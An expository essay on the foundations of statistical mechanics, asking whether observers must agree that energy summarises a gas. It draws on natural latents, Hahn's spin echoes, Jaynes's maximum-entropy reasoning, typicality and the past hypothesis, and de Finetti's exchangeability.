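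Albrecht and Phillips conclude that the randomness of gases and liquids comes from quantum mechanics, not from ignorance of facts someone could have known. They expect the Boltzmann distribution to follow from the quantum state of the molecules, without assuming equal probabilities. Their calculation treats molecules as tiny billiard balls with the narrowest possible spread of positions and momenta, so it is an estimate and does not derive that distribution.

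The doubling calculation requires only that two states can agree on every measured digit and differ in the rest. It doesn't depend on how probable the unmeasured digits are. It shows that such states will soon look different, but not that the observer should consider all the later possibilities equally likely.

### What a few missing digits cost

Wentworth's random-function argument in *Maybe Insensitive Functions are a Natural Ontology Generator?* does make an assumption about probabilities. In it, a separate coin toss settles the function's output for each possible input, and an observer knows the whole function and all but 50 of its million inputs. There are

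N = 2⁵⁰ ≈ 1.13 × 10¹⁵

ways to fill in the missing ones. The observer works out what share of these give the output 1, and uses that share, p, as the probability.

Because the outputs are N separate coin tosses, p is extremely close to 1/2. If we write p = 1/2 + ε, the average of ε² is 1/(4N). Knowing that a yes/no question has probability 1/2 + ε instead of 1/2 gives about 2ε²/ln 2 bits of information when ε is small. The average information is therefore

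1 / (2N ln 2) ≈ 6 × 10⁻¹⁶ bits.

This counts all N ways of filling in the missing inputs as equally probable. Other beliefs about the same 50 inputs give different results.

| What the observer believes about the 50 missing inputs | Average information about the output |
|---|---|
| Each is equally likely to be 0 or 1, independently | 6 × 10⁻¹⁶ bits |
| Each has a 90 per cent chance of being 1, independently | 0.00004 bits |
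| Each has a 99.9 per cent chance of being 1, independently | 0.83 bits |
| All 50 are the same, and equally likely to be 0s or 1s | 0.5 bits |

The argument still holds under a fairly strong bias, as the second row shows. It fails if the observer is nearly certain of each input or knows how the inputs are related. So the conclusion requires the observer's probability to be spread over a very large number of combinations, though they need not be exactly equally likely.

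Wentworth contrasts random functions with voting functions, which are in one sense the least sensitive of all. Suppose the output is whichever of 0 and 1 is more common among the million inputs. An observer who is missing 50 of them still has about 0.99 bits of information about the result. If two observers are missing different sets of 50, and each goes by the majority of the inputs they can see, they will disagree only about once in 300 cases. Wentworth expects this kind of agreement between observers of a gas, but it depends on how much they can see. If all the inputs are independent and each observer sees a different half of them, they will agree only about half the time.

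### Order that comes back

An experiment from 1950 shows that information can disappear from every ordinary reading without being lost. The nucleus of a hydrogen atom behaves like a small spinning magnet, and in a strong magnetic field its axis sweeps round in a circle. In *Spin Echoes*, Hahn (1950) used a short radio pulse to set the nuclei in a liquid turning in step at about 30 million turns a second, which produced a signal in a coil. The field was slightly stronger in some parts of the liquid than in others, so some nuclei turned faster, and the signal died away as they fell out of step. Hahn then applied a second pulse. After a further wait equal to the time between the two pulses, the signal reappeared on its own. In one test with glycerine, the pulses were half a millisecond apart, long enough for about 15,000 turns.

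In *Free Nuclear Induction* (1953), Hahn compares the nuclei to runners who start together on a circular track, each at their own constant speed. After a while they seem to be scattered at random. If the referee fires a gun and they all turn round, they will arrive back at the starting line at the same moment. The second pulse has the same effect. Suppose that when it comes, one nucleus is 70 degrees ahead of the average and another is 40 degrees behind. The pulse reverses these angles, so the first is now 70 degrees behind and the second 40 degrees ahead. The first is still faster, so it catches up with the average at the same moment that the second falls back to it.

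Lavis (2004), in *The Spin-Echo System Reconsidered*, simulated 500 such magnets. Their average alignment starts at 1 and falls to roughly zero, about what 500 randomly pointing magnets would give (zero, plus or minus about 0.03). After a reversal at time 100, it returns to 1 at time 200. The Boltzmann entropy rises and then falls, while the Gibbs entropy stays constant.

The physicist John Blatt used the echo in 1959 to argue against coarse-graining. People justified grouping microstates by saying that nobody could detect the differences within a group, but the experimenter had used those differences with ordinary laboratory equipment. Frigg's *A Field Guide to Recent Work on the Foundations of Statistical Mechanics* (2008) reports that Ridderbos and Redhead later made a similar case. They argued that the nuclei only appeared to have reached equilibrium, because the second pulse would have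 produced no echo if they really had. Their 1998 paper instead attributes irreversible behaviour to a system's contact with its surroundings.

The echo is evidence that observers can differ in more than precision. Two samples may both give no signal even though one received a pulse half a millisecond ago. An observer with only a receiving coil can't tell them apart, but one who can also send the right pulse will get an echo from only one of them. That observer has a reason to remember the time of the first pulse, which isn't a conserved quantity and which the other observer could never use.

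How much this matters for an ordinary gas depends on whether anyone could do the same to its molecules. In the nineteenth century, Josef Loschmidt imagined reversing the velocity of every molecule in a gas so that it retraced its past. Jeener (2023), in *More on the demons of thermodynamics*, objects to an article by Katie Robertson that presents Hahn's echo as a real example of this reversal. He points out that Hahn explained the echo by the ordinary motion of nuclei that don't affect one another, with no violation of the second law. Lavis similarly notes that each magnet in the model keeps its own rate of turning forever, so the system mixes only in a limited sense. It resembles the one-dimensional gases with extra conserved quantities in this respect.

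Without collisions, a small error in a nucleus's rate of turning produces an error in its direction that grows in proportion to time. In a gas, errors grow exponentially, just as fast after a reversal as before it. If errors double at each collision, a 1-nanometre error in position in an otherwise perfect reversal would put the molecules about a centimetre off course after 24 collisions. Each molecule in air collides about a thousand times in a microsecond, so making air retrace that microsecond would require a reversal about 10³⁰⁰ times more accurate than the result.

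Even in Hahn's liquids, the echo gets weaker the longer one waits, because nuclei disturb their neighbours and molecules drift into places where the field is different. In liquids the echo takes between a fraction of a millisecond and several seconds to fade, after which knowing the time of the first pulse helps neither observer. Wentworth's claim about a gas applies after "a relatively short time", and the length of that time depends on what else the observers can do to the gas.

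*Consistent thermodynamics for spin echoes* (2010) argues that the entropy never falls, and only appears to when we describe the directions of the nuclei but leave out their positions. As the nuclei fall out of step, each one's direction becomes related to its position, because its position determines how fast it turns. An entropy that includes this relationship stays constant until outside disturbances increase it. So the two observers might also agree by adding a variable, although the observer without the pulse would have no use for it.

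### Solids and written records

The letters on a printed page can last for centuries, though no law of physics conserves them. Ink stays where it is because its particles would need extra energy to move, and heat rarely supplies enough. By the standard formula for escape over an energy barrier, a particle at 300 K making 10¹³ attempts a second will cross a barrier of 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules in about two hours. If the barrier is 50% higher, crossing it will take about 50,000 years.

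A solid can therefore have a very long summary. A page of 3,000 random letters contains about 14,000 bits, all of which help an observer predict what the page looks like tomorrow. Wentworth's general theory allows for this, since the text is a natural latent if the two parts are the page today and the page tomorrow. But the gas argument, in which collisions wipe out everything except a few numbers, doesn't apply.

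Because solids have so many lasting details, what an observer finds depends much more on the instrument than it does for a gas. A magnetic tape looks like a plain brown strip, but playing it produces an hour of music. Someone who could only look at the tape and someone who could only play it would both have accurate and lasting summaries, with almost nothing in common. Someone who could do both could learn both summaries, as Wentworth expects, but couldn't work out either one from the other.

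### Observers who can't do the calculation

An observer might lack computing power instead of precision. In *Observer Theory* (2023), Stephen Wolfram argues that this limit gives rise to the second law of thermodynamics. Molecules follow simple rules, but he thinks there is generally no shortcut to working out the consequences, a property he calls computational irreducibility. Observers do far less computation than the world around them, so they describe the details as random and use the laws of fluids instead. For Wolfram, to observe is to treat many different states as equivalent. A piston does this by moving as one object in response to the combined impacts of many molecules.

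The molecules in a litre of air have about 10³¹ collisions a second. A computer that could process 10¹⁸ collisions a second would take about 400,000 years to follow the gas for one second. The total energy is much easier to track, because an observer only has to calculate it once.

However, observers limited by computation converge on the same summary much more slowly than observers limited by precision. Suppose two observers both know the exact microstate of a classical gas, and one has a thousand times as much computing power as the other. Following n collisions of each molecule takes n steps, with roughly n digits in each step, so the work grows at least as fast as n². The observer with more computing power can then predict up to about 30 times as many collisions. A thousandfold improvement in precision added only ten collisions, regardless of how many the observer could already predict.

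Observers with the same computing power can also differ in what they know how to compute. An encrypted message looks random to anyone without the key, but someone with the key can read it at once. Trying every possible 128-bit key at 10¹⁸ a second would take trillions of years. Wolfram says some pockets with shortcuts will always exist, and that observers rely on finding them. This explains why a limited observer can find some simple description, but not why two observers must find the same one. For a real gas the question may not arise, because imprecise measurements will ruin a prediction long before a lack of computing power does.

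### Is coarse-graining a choice?

An essay from February 2026 challenges the idea that intelligent systems will converge on one set of concepts, and treats Wentworth's gas as the best case for that idea. Its author accepts the theorems about natural latents but disputes the further claim that the world contains such variables for any observer to find. The author argues that even for a gas, somebody has to choose how to divide phase space into cells, and that the microphysics doesn't determine this choice.

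That is true, but the size of the cells matters little here. Making every cell a thousand times smaller adds the same amount to the entropy of every state with a given number of molecules, so differences in entropy between those states don't change. Energy is a function of the microstate, so defining it requires no cells. The choice of variables matters more, as the example of the two kinds of argon showed, and on this point the essay agrees with Soto.

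The author also points out that the usual explanation of why entropy increases assumes that the universe began in a very special state. Energy conservation doesn't need this assumption, but the claim that everything else is lost needs a similar one, that the unmeasured digits aren't arranged in some special way. In the spin echo, a pulse half a millisecond earlier had arranged them in such a way.

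Some of the essay's other points affect the gas argument less. One is that the standard counting argument for the Maxwell-Boltzmann distribution fails for liquids because it assumes that molecules don't interact. But an isolated liquid also conserves energy, and in classical mechanics its molecules have the same distribution of velocities. The author also asks what temperature can be a summary of, since a gas of molecules and a gas of light have nothing microscopic in common. Yet if the two are in equilibrium, we can learn the temperature of both by measuring either one. This satisfies the redundancy condition, which doesn't require the parts to be made of the same thing.

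The author next considers AI systems, whose internal concepts often resemble one another. Most of these systems learned from photographs and text that people chose to produce, using cameras and microphones designed around human senses, so the resemblance may come from the data. That is a good reason not to count the resemblance as independent support for Wentworth's claim, although his argument about the gas does not depend on it.

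The essay's author stresses that nobody gets information without a physical interaction. A thermometer, for example, has to take a little heat from the bath it measures. Different instruments interact with the world differently, so they give different data. But if measuring something involves exchanging energy with it, as the author holds, then energy is relevant to all observers, whatever else their instruments respond to. By contrast, the difference between A1 and A2 is relevant only to observers who have something like whifnium.

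## Whether ignorance can explain what a gas does

Observers may agree that energy summarises a gas because of how the gas behaves, or only because they are all ignorant of the same details. Some philosophers and physicists think shared ignorance can't be the reason. Ice melts in warm water and gases spread through their containers whatever anyone knows about the molecules. They argue that if probabilities help to explain these events, those probabilities can't be descriptions of what someone doesn't know.

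### The objection

Albert (2000), in *Time and Chance*, criticises the idea that we should give equal probabilities to equal volumes of phase space because we have no reason to favour any of them. A review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews illustrates the problem with a melting ice cube. If the probabilities express our ignorance, the explanation describes how our ignorance of the cube's microstate becomes ignorance of a puddle's microstate, but that change isn't enough to melt ice.

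For a gas, the argument has four premises:

1. A gas spreads through its box whatever anyone knows about it.
2. An explanation of why it spreads must cite something that makes a difference to whether it spreads.
3. The usual explanation cites the probabilities of microstates.
4. If those probabilities describe what someone knows, then by the first premise they make no difference.

So if the usual explanation is a good one, its probabilities describe something other than knowledge.

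Popper makes a similar point in *Unended Quest* about a gas that drives a piston. If most of the molecules happen to be in the left half of a cylinder, someone who slides in a piston at that moment will get work from them without knowing where they are. If the gas is evenly spread, knowing the position of every molecule doesn't help anyone get work from it. The momentum of the molecules drives the piston, whether or not anyone knows about it.

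Popper was arguing against the physicist Leo Szilard, who had imagined a gas of one molecule in a cylinder. Someone who knows which half the molecule is in can insert a piston and let the molecule push it, which yields up to kT ln 2 of work, or 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules at 300 K. Popper replied that gears could lift a weight whichever way the piston moved, so nobody would need to know where the molecule was. He accepted that a one-molecule gas would then violate the second law. He was right that nobody needs to know, but by Landauer's principle the machine would not violate the law. The piston ends up on one side or the other depending on where the molecule was, so its position is a one-bit record, and resetting it takes at least as much work as the molecule supplied.

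### Entropy without an observer

Goldstein and colleagues argue that heat flows from hot to cold in distant stars, where nobody is watching, and did so before humans existed. They therefore see no reason to mention observers when explaining which way it flows. A defender of the ignorance account might reply that only a rational observer's beliefs count. Goldstein and colleagues answer that the explanation then depends on there being a correct distribution, whether or not anyone believes it.

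They also argue that ignorance can give the wrong entropy. Suppose an isolated room contains a battery-powered heater, and we think it is equally likely to be on or off. If it is on, ten minutes of heating will raise the room's entropy by, say, 2,000 joules per kelvin. The Gibbs entropy of our distribution will rise by about 1,000, but the actual rise will be either 2,000 or zero. Jaynes could accept this example, because he said in 1965 that the Gibbs entropy matches the measured entropy only for an equilibrium distribution, and an even mixture of a warm room and a cool one is not one.

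Goldstein and colleagues instead defend Boltzmann's explanation. Suppose a partition confines the 2.5 × 10²² molecules in a litre box to the left half, and someone removes the partition. Of all the microstates with the same energy, only about one in 10^(7.5 × 10²¹) has every molecule on the left, while nearly all the others have the gas spread evenly. Unless something about the molecules' motion prevents it, the gas should soon reach one of the evenly spread microstates.

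Liouville's theorem proves part of this. The points for which the gas occupies the left half fill a region whose volume stays the same as they move. So at any later time, at most one in 10^(7.5 × 10²¹) of them can be in the much smaller region where the gas occupies only the left quarter. This makes the entropy very unlikely to fall that far, but it doesn't show that the entropy will rise. In the 1970s Oscar Lanford proved that, for most microstates, a very dilute gas of hard balls follows Boltzmann's equation, under which entropy never falls. His proof covers only about a fifth of the average time between collisions, which in air is roughly 0.2 nanoseconds. In 2024 Yu Deng, Zaher Hani and Xiao Ma extended the result to much longer times.

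This explanation relies on how most microstates behave and assumes that the gas is in one of that majority. Goldstein and colleagues call such behaviour typical and distinguish typicality from chance. The digits of π look like most sequences of digits, with each digit apparently making up about a tenth of the total, although they are not random. Similarly, a gas's microstate can behave like most others even if nobody drew it at random.

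A claim about "most" microstates requires a measure, but many measures give the same result. For the million molecules described earlier, fewer than one microstate in 10⁸⁰ has a clearly uneven split. Even if the weights are unequal, as long as no microstate gets more than 10⁵⁰ times its equal share, the clearly uneven ones together get less than one part in 10³⁰ of the total weight.

Quantum mechanics provides a more direct argument against using ignorance to explain what a gas does. Goldstein and colleagues describe isolated systems whose complete quantum state is definite, so the quantum version of the Gibbs entropy is always zero. Under common conditions, each small part still comes to look as if it were in thermal equilibrium, and an experiment has confirmed this for a system with as few as six degrees of freedom. The parts would settle down even if someone knew the complete state and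 so had nothing left to learn about it.

### Causes and predictions

Jaynes answers by separating causes from predictions. The motion of the molecules makes the gas spread, and we use probabilities to predict what it will do when we know only a few large-scale variables. He saw no mystery in irreversibility, because almost all the microstates that fit the present macrostate lead to the same large-scale behaviour. He thought we would need an explanation only if we didn't observe that behaviour.

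This reply answers the objection by giving up the third premise, since ignorance is no longer part of the explanation. But Boltzmann also made the claim about the majority of microstates, and it concerns volumes and motion. Jaynes and the Boltzmannians still disagree about whether we need a reason to think that the actual microstate belongs to the majority.

Jaynes gave another argument in *Macroscopic Prediction* (1985), which *An Undergraduate Reading Of: Macroscopic Prediction by E.T. Jaynes* quotes. He says that if a large-scale result is reproducible, any microscopic details that were not reproduced must be irrelevant to it. His examples include heat conduction, shock waves and lasers, which experimenters can reproduce by controlling only a few quantities.

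For a gas, this comes close to defining a natural summary without using probabilities. If one mole of helium with 3,741 joules of thermal energy settles in a 24.9-litre box, its pressure will be about 100 kilopascals. A hundred boxes prepared this way will all have the same pressure, although no two will have the same microstate. So the pressure depends on the energy, the number of atoms and the volume, and not on anything that varied between the boxes.

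The argument assumes that the result repeats, so it can't explain why. It also leaves out circumstances that repeat without anyone controlling them. Jaynes says uncontrolled circumstances are "very likely not to be reproduced", but the Earth's gravity is the same in every trial on a laboratory bench. The microstate may likewise be typical in every trial without anyone controlling it. If so, its typicality is highly relevant to the result, and we overlook it because it never varies.

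### A second law from an entropy that never changes

By Liouville's theorem, the Gibbs entropy of an isolated system stays constant. Jaynes used this result in a short proof of the second law, though critics had long taken it to show that Gibbs entropy can't be the entropy of thermodynamics, which rises. His proof covers any change in which no heat enters or leaves, such as moving a piston. The steps are easy to follow for a mole of gas that expands from half a box to fill the whole box.

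- Before the expansion the gas is in equilibrium. The maxent distribution for its energy describes it, and the Gibbs entropy of this distribution equals the entropy an experimenter would measure.
- The gas expands, and the distribution changes with the motion of the molecules. Its Gibbs entropy stays the same.
- When the gas has settled, the experimenter measures its new state. The new measured entropy is the greatest that any distribution with the right energy can have.
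- The old distribution, carried forward by the motion, also has the right energy if it predicts the experiment correctly. Its entropy therefore can't exceed the new measured entropy.

Writing S_G for the Gibbs entropy of the distribution that we carry forward and S for the measured entropy, we have

S(before) = S_G(before) = S_G(after) ≤ S(after).

In this example the measured entropy rises by R ln 2, or 5.76 joules per kelvin, while S_G doesn't change.

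Jaynes also put the argument in terms of reproducibility. Let W₀ be the phase-space volume of the microstates that an experimenter may produce in the initial setup, and W′ the volume of all microstates that fit the final macrostate. The motion carries the initial region to a new region of the same volume. If the experiment always ends in the same macrostate, this new region must fit inside that macrostate's region, so W′ can't be smaller than W₀. This version also applies to states that are not in equilibrium.

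One objection is that the proof gets its entropy increase by discarding information. After the expansion, the distribution carried forward still implies that every molecule was recently in the left half. The new maxent distribution omits this information, which amounts to one bit per molecule and accounts for exactly the increase of 5.76 joules per kelvin. Jaynes had criticised other physicists for doing something similar when they smoothed the distribution within small cells of phase space. He called the resulting increase in entropy an artificial effect of the smoothing.

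Jaynes replied that the final entropy counts every way in which the final macrostate could arise, including ways that this experiment could not have produced. That is what "entropy" means to an experimenter who measures only energy, volume and pressure, so nobody has to forget anything. The discarded information also makes no practical difference to later experiments, as long as nobody can reverse the molecules' motion. Hahn's spin echo is the exception, so Jaynes limited his second law to systems that start in complete thermal equilibrium. The only practical test he could offer was that the system had been quiet for long enough, and we can learn how long that is only from experience.

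The proof also assumes that the gas reaches equilibrium. Goldstein and colleagues fault a similar argument by the physicist Richard Tolman, which compares the entropy at a special starting time with the entropy later but doesn't show that it keeps rising in between. Jaynes's proof for equilibrium states doesn't show this either. Myrvold's *On the Relation of the Laws of Thermodynamics to Statistical Mechanics* (2024) separates the second law, which concerns heat and work, from the principle that isolated systems reach equilibrium. Jaynes's proof is about the second law, so even if it is sound, it doesn't explain why the gas spreads.

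### The wrong past

The laws of mechanics work equally well in both directions of time, so we can run the same reasoning backwards. Suppose a large, isolated tub of water at 20 °C contains an ice cube that weighed 18 grams an hour ago and has since half melted. The ice that melted gained 11 joules per kelvin of entropy and the water lost 10.25, so the total rose by 0.75. By Liouville's theorem, at most one in 10^(2 × 10²²) of the microstates that fit the tub as it is now came from a whole cube. Someone who applies maxent to the present macrostate and calculates backwards should therefore be almost certain that the cube was never whole, and conclude that the ice most likely formed by itself in liquid water.

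Boltzmann's explanation has the same problem, since most microstates that fit the tub lead to higher entropy in both directions of time. Goldstein and colleagues deal with it by adding the past hypothesis, that the universe began in a macrostate of very low entropy, with a microstate typical of that macrostate. They suggest that this may be a law of physics. Albert proposes something similar but adds a uniform probability distribution over the microstates that fit both the past hypothesis and the present macrostate. Goldstein and colleagues think the extra precision is empty because the universe has only one history, so nobody can test one initial distribution against another unless some observable event is almost certain under one and almost impossible under the other. Winsberg (2004) argues in *Can Conditioning on the “Past Hypothesis” Militate Against the Reversibility Objections?* that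 Albert's proposal fails to explain why all thermodynamic behaviour has a direction in time.

As a remedy, Jaynes wrote in 1965 that we must learn to construct distributions that include whatever we know about a system's past as well as its present state. The comments on *An Undergraduate Reading Of* cite his later method, maximum caliber, which counts possible histories instead of possible states. Including the fact that the cube was whole an hour ago rules out all the histories in which it formed by itself.

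But our only evidence that the cube was whole comes from memories, photographs and other records, which are part of the present macrostate. If we applied maxent to that whole macrostate, we would conclude that the records, too, had probably formed by chance. To treat them as evidence about the past, we already have to assume that the past had lower entropy. Jaynes therefore needs something like the past hypothesis as well. He can call it information, but it is correct only if the universe did begin in a low-entropy state.

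His argument from reproducibility depends on a similar unstated assumption. It works forwards in time because experimenters choose how an experiment starts and then see how it ends. If they can do this only because the past had low entropy, as some philosophers think, then their control can't explain why entropy rises.

### Reasonable beliefs and sensitive dynamics

Goldstein and colleagues quote the philosopher David Wallace, who agrees that "my coffee will almost certainly cool" is a statement about the coffee and not about his beliefs. Wallace finds it mysterious what such probabilities could be if the underlying laws are deterministic. Myrvold answers that a forecast of probable rain is still about tomorrow's weather, not an imaginary collection of similar days. In the same way, he treats entropy as a property of a probability distribution but holds that statements using it are about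 individual gases.

In earlier work, Myrvold combines reasonable beliefs about a system's initial state with the dynamics that act on it. For example, suppose a wheel has 36 equal sectors, alternately red and black, and we want to know which colour will stop at a pointer. One person thinks the wheel is equally likely to rotate by any amount between five and six full turns. Another thinks larger amounts are more likely, with the probability density rising steadily from zero at five turns.

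| Wheel | First person's probability of black | Second person's probability of black |
|---|---|---|
| One red half, then one black half | 50% | 75% |
| 36 alternating sectors | 50% | 51.4% |
| 36 sectors, with a range of ten turns instead of one | 50% | 50.14% |

The two people still have different kinds of belief, but the wheel makes the difference matter less and less. Someone who was certain that the wheel would turn exactly 5.01 times would still disagree with both. Myrvold's approach excludes such a person because nobody who spins a wheel by hand could reasonably be so sure. In a gas, collisions have the same effect as the wheel's narrow sectors, but far more strongly.

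This partly answers the explanatory objection. The two people's beliefs don't affect where the wheel stops, but the sensitivity that brings their probabilities together also helps to explain why about half of all spins end on black, whoever is watching. The word "reasonable" still needs a defence, because it rules out beliefs concentrated on very fine details, and such beliefs might be true.

### Agreement through exchangeable beliefs

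Herrmann, Levinstein and Mohseni (2025), in *Chance is in the Map, not the Territory*, try to explain talk of objective chances using beliefs alone. Imagine drawing coloured marbles from an urn. Your beliefs are exchangeable if the order of the colours makes no difference to the probability you give a sequence, so that "red, blue, red" is as likely as "blue, red, red". This is weaker than independence, because you can still learn from the draws. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that if your beliefs about an endless sequence are exchangeable, the probability of any particular series of n draws with r reds is

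P = ∫ θʳ (1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ʳ p(θ) dθ.

You therefore reason exactly as if there were an unknown chance θ of drawing red, with p(θ) as your opinion about it, even if you don't believe in chances.

People with different opinions also come to agree. Suppose Ann thinks every θ is equally likely, while Ben starts out as if he had thought the same and then seen nine reds and one blue.

| Draws so far | Ann's probability that the next is red | Ben's probability that the next is red |
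|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 83% |
| 100, of which 60 were red | 59.8% | 62.5% |
| 1,000, of which 600 were red | 60.0% | 60.3% |

Herrmann and colleagues suspect a connection with natural latents but leave it for later work. The connection is clear in this example because θ, like the coin's bias, is approximately a natural latent for any two large batches of draws. Ann and Ben can share θ as a summary without thinking of it as a physical property of the urn.

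Some commenters on *Chance is in the Map, not the Territory* object that probabilities could be in the territory as well as the map, and they point to quantum mechanics. Herrmann agrees that de Finetti's theorem doesn't rule out real chances, and says it shows only that ordinary statistical reasoning doesn't need them.

A more serious difficulty for the gas is that the theorem describes beliefs and doesn't guarantee that the world will match them. Suppose the urn's mechanism produces one red marble, then two blue, four red, eight blue, and so on. The share of reds will swing between about one third and two thirds forever. Ann and Ben were both certain that the share would settle down, and both were wrong. In *De Finetti's theorem without symmetries?*, Schwarz objects that the theory requires symmetries which rational beliefs shouldn't have. For instance, after a thousand draws that alternate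 between red and blue, Ann still gives red a probability of 50 per cent, although most people would expect the pattern to continue. Schwarz also says, in *De Finetti's Gambit* (2025), that de Finetti's view of chance has not been widely accepted.

Barrett and Chen (2025), in *Algorithmic Randomness, Exchangeability, and the Principal Principle*, add the missing physical part by combining exchangeable beliefs with laws that require the world's history to be random in a precise mathematical sense. This requirement rules out patterns like the doubling runs. They then derive the rule that a rational person's degree of belief should match a known chance. In this account, the laws explain the stable frequencies that people learn through their exchangeable beliefs.

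### Why observers agree about energy

"Energy summarises the gas" can describe the gas or what people expect of it. As a claim about the gas, it means that for nearly all microstates with a given energy, number of molecules and volume, an ordinary instrument will show nearly the same thing once the gas has settled. This refers to an instrument and to a measure over microstates, but not to anyone's beliefs. As a claim about expectations, it means that someone who knows the energy, number of molecules and volume gives almost no weight to anything else in an old reading when predicting the gas's behaviour.

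A claim about what observers expect of a gas and a claim about what the gas does can each be true without the other. Before 2006, physicists who knew nothing about extra conserved quantities could all have expected energy and atom number to summarise Kinoshita's rubidium gases, and they would all have been wrong. Gas also settled into equilibrium long before anyone existed to expect it.

The physical claim can therefore explain why observers agree. People who leave out the energy predict badly, and people who track many other details predict no better than those who don't, so both have reason to settle on the same short list of variables. The shared expectation can't explain their agreement, because it also needs explaining. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem applies only once the observers' predictions agree.

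The physical claim covers nearly all microstates, so applying it to a particular box also requires assuming that the box's microstate is not an exception. This is a further fact about the gas, and neither its energy nor the laws of motion guarantee it. Goldstein and colleagues trace it to the start of the universe, while Jaynes would say that we have no reason to expect an exception. If the assumption were false for some box, the molecules might all rush into one corner, which would surprise every observer who had relied on the energy.
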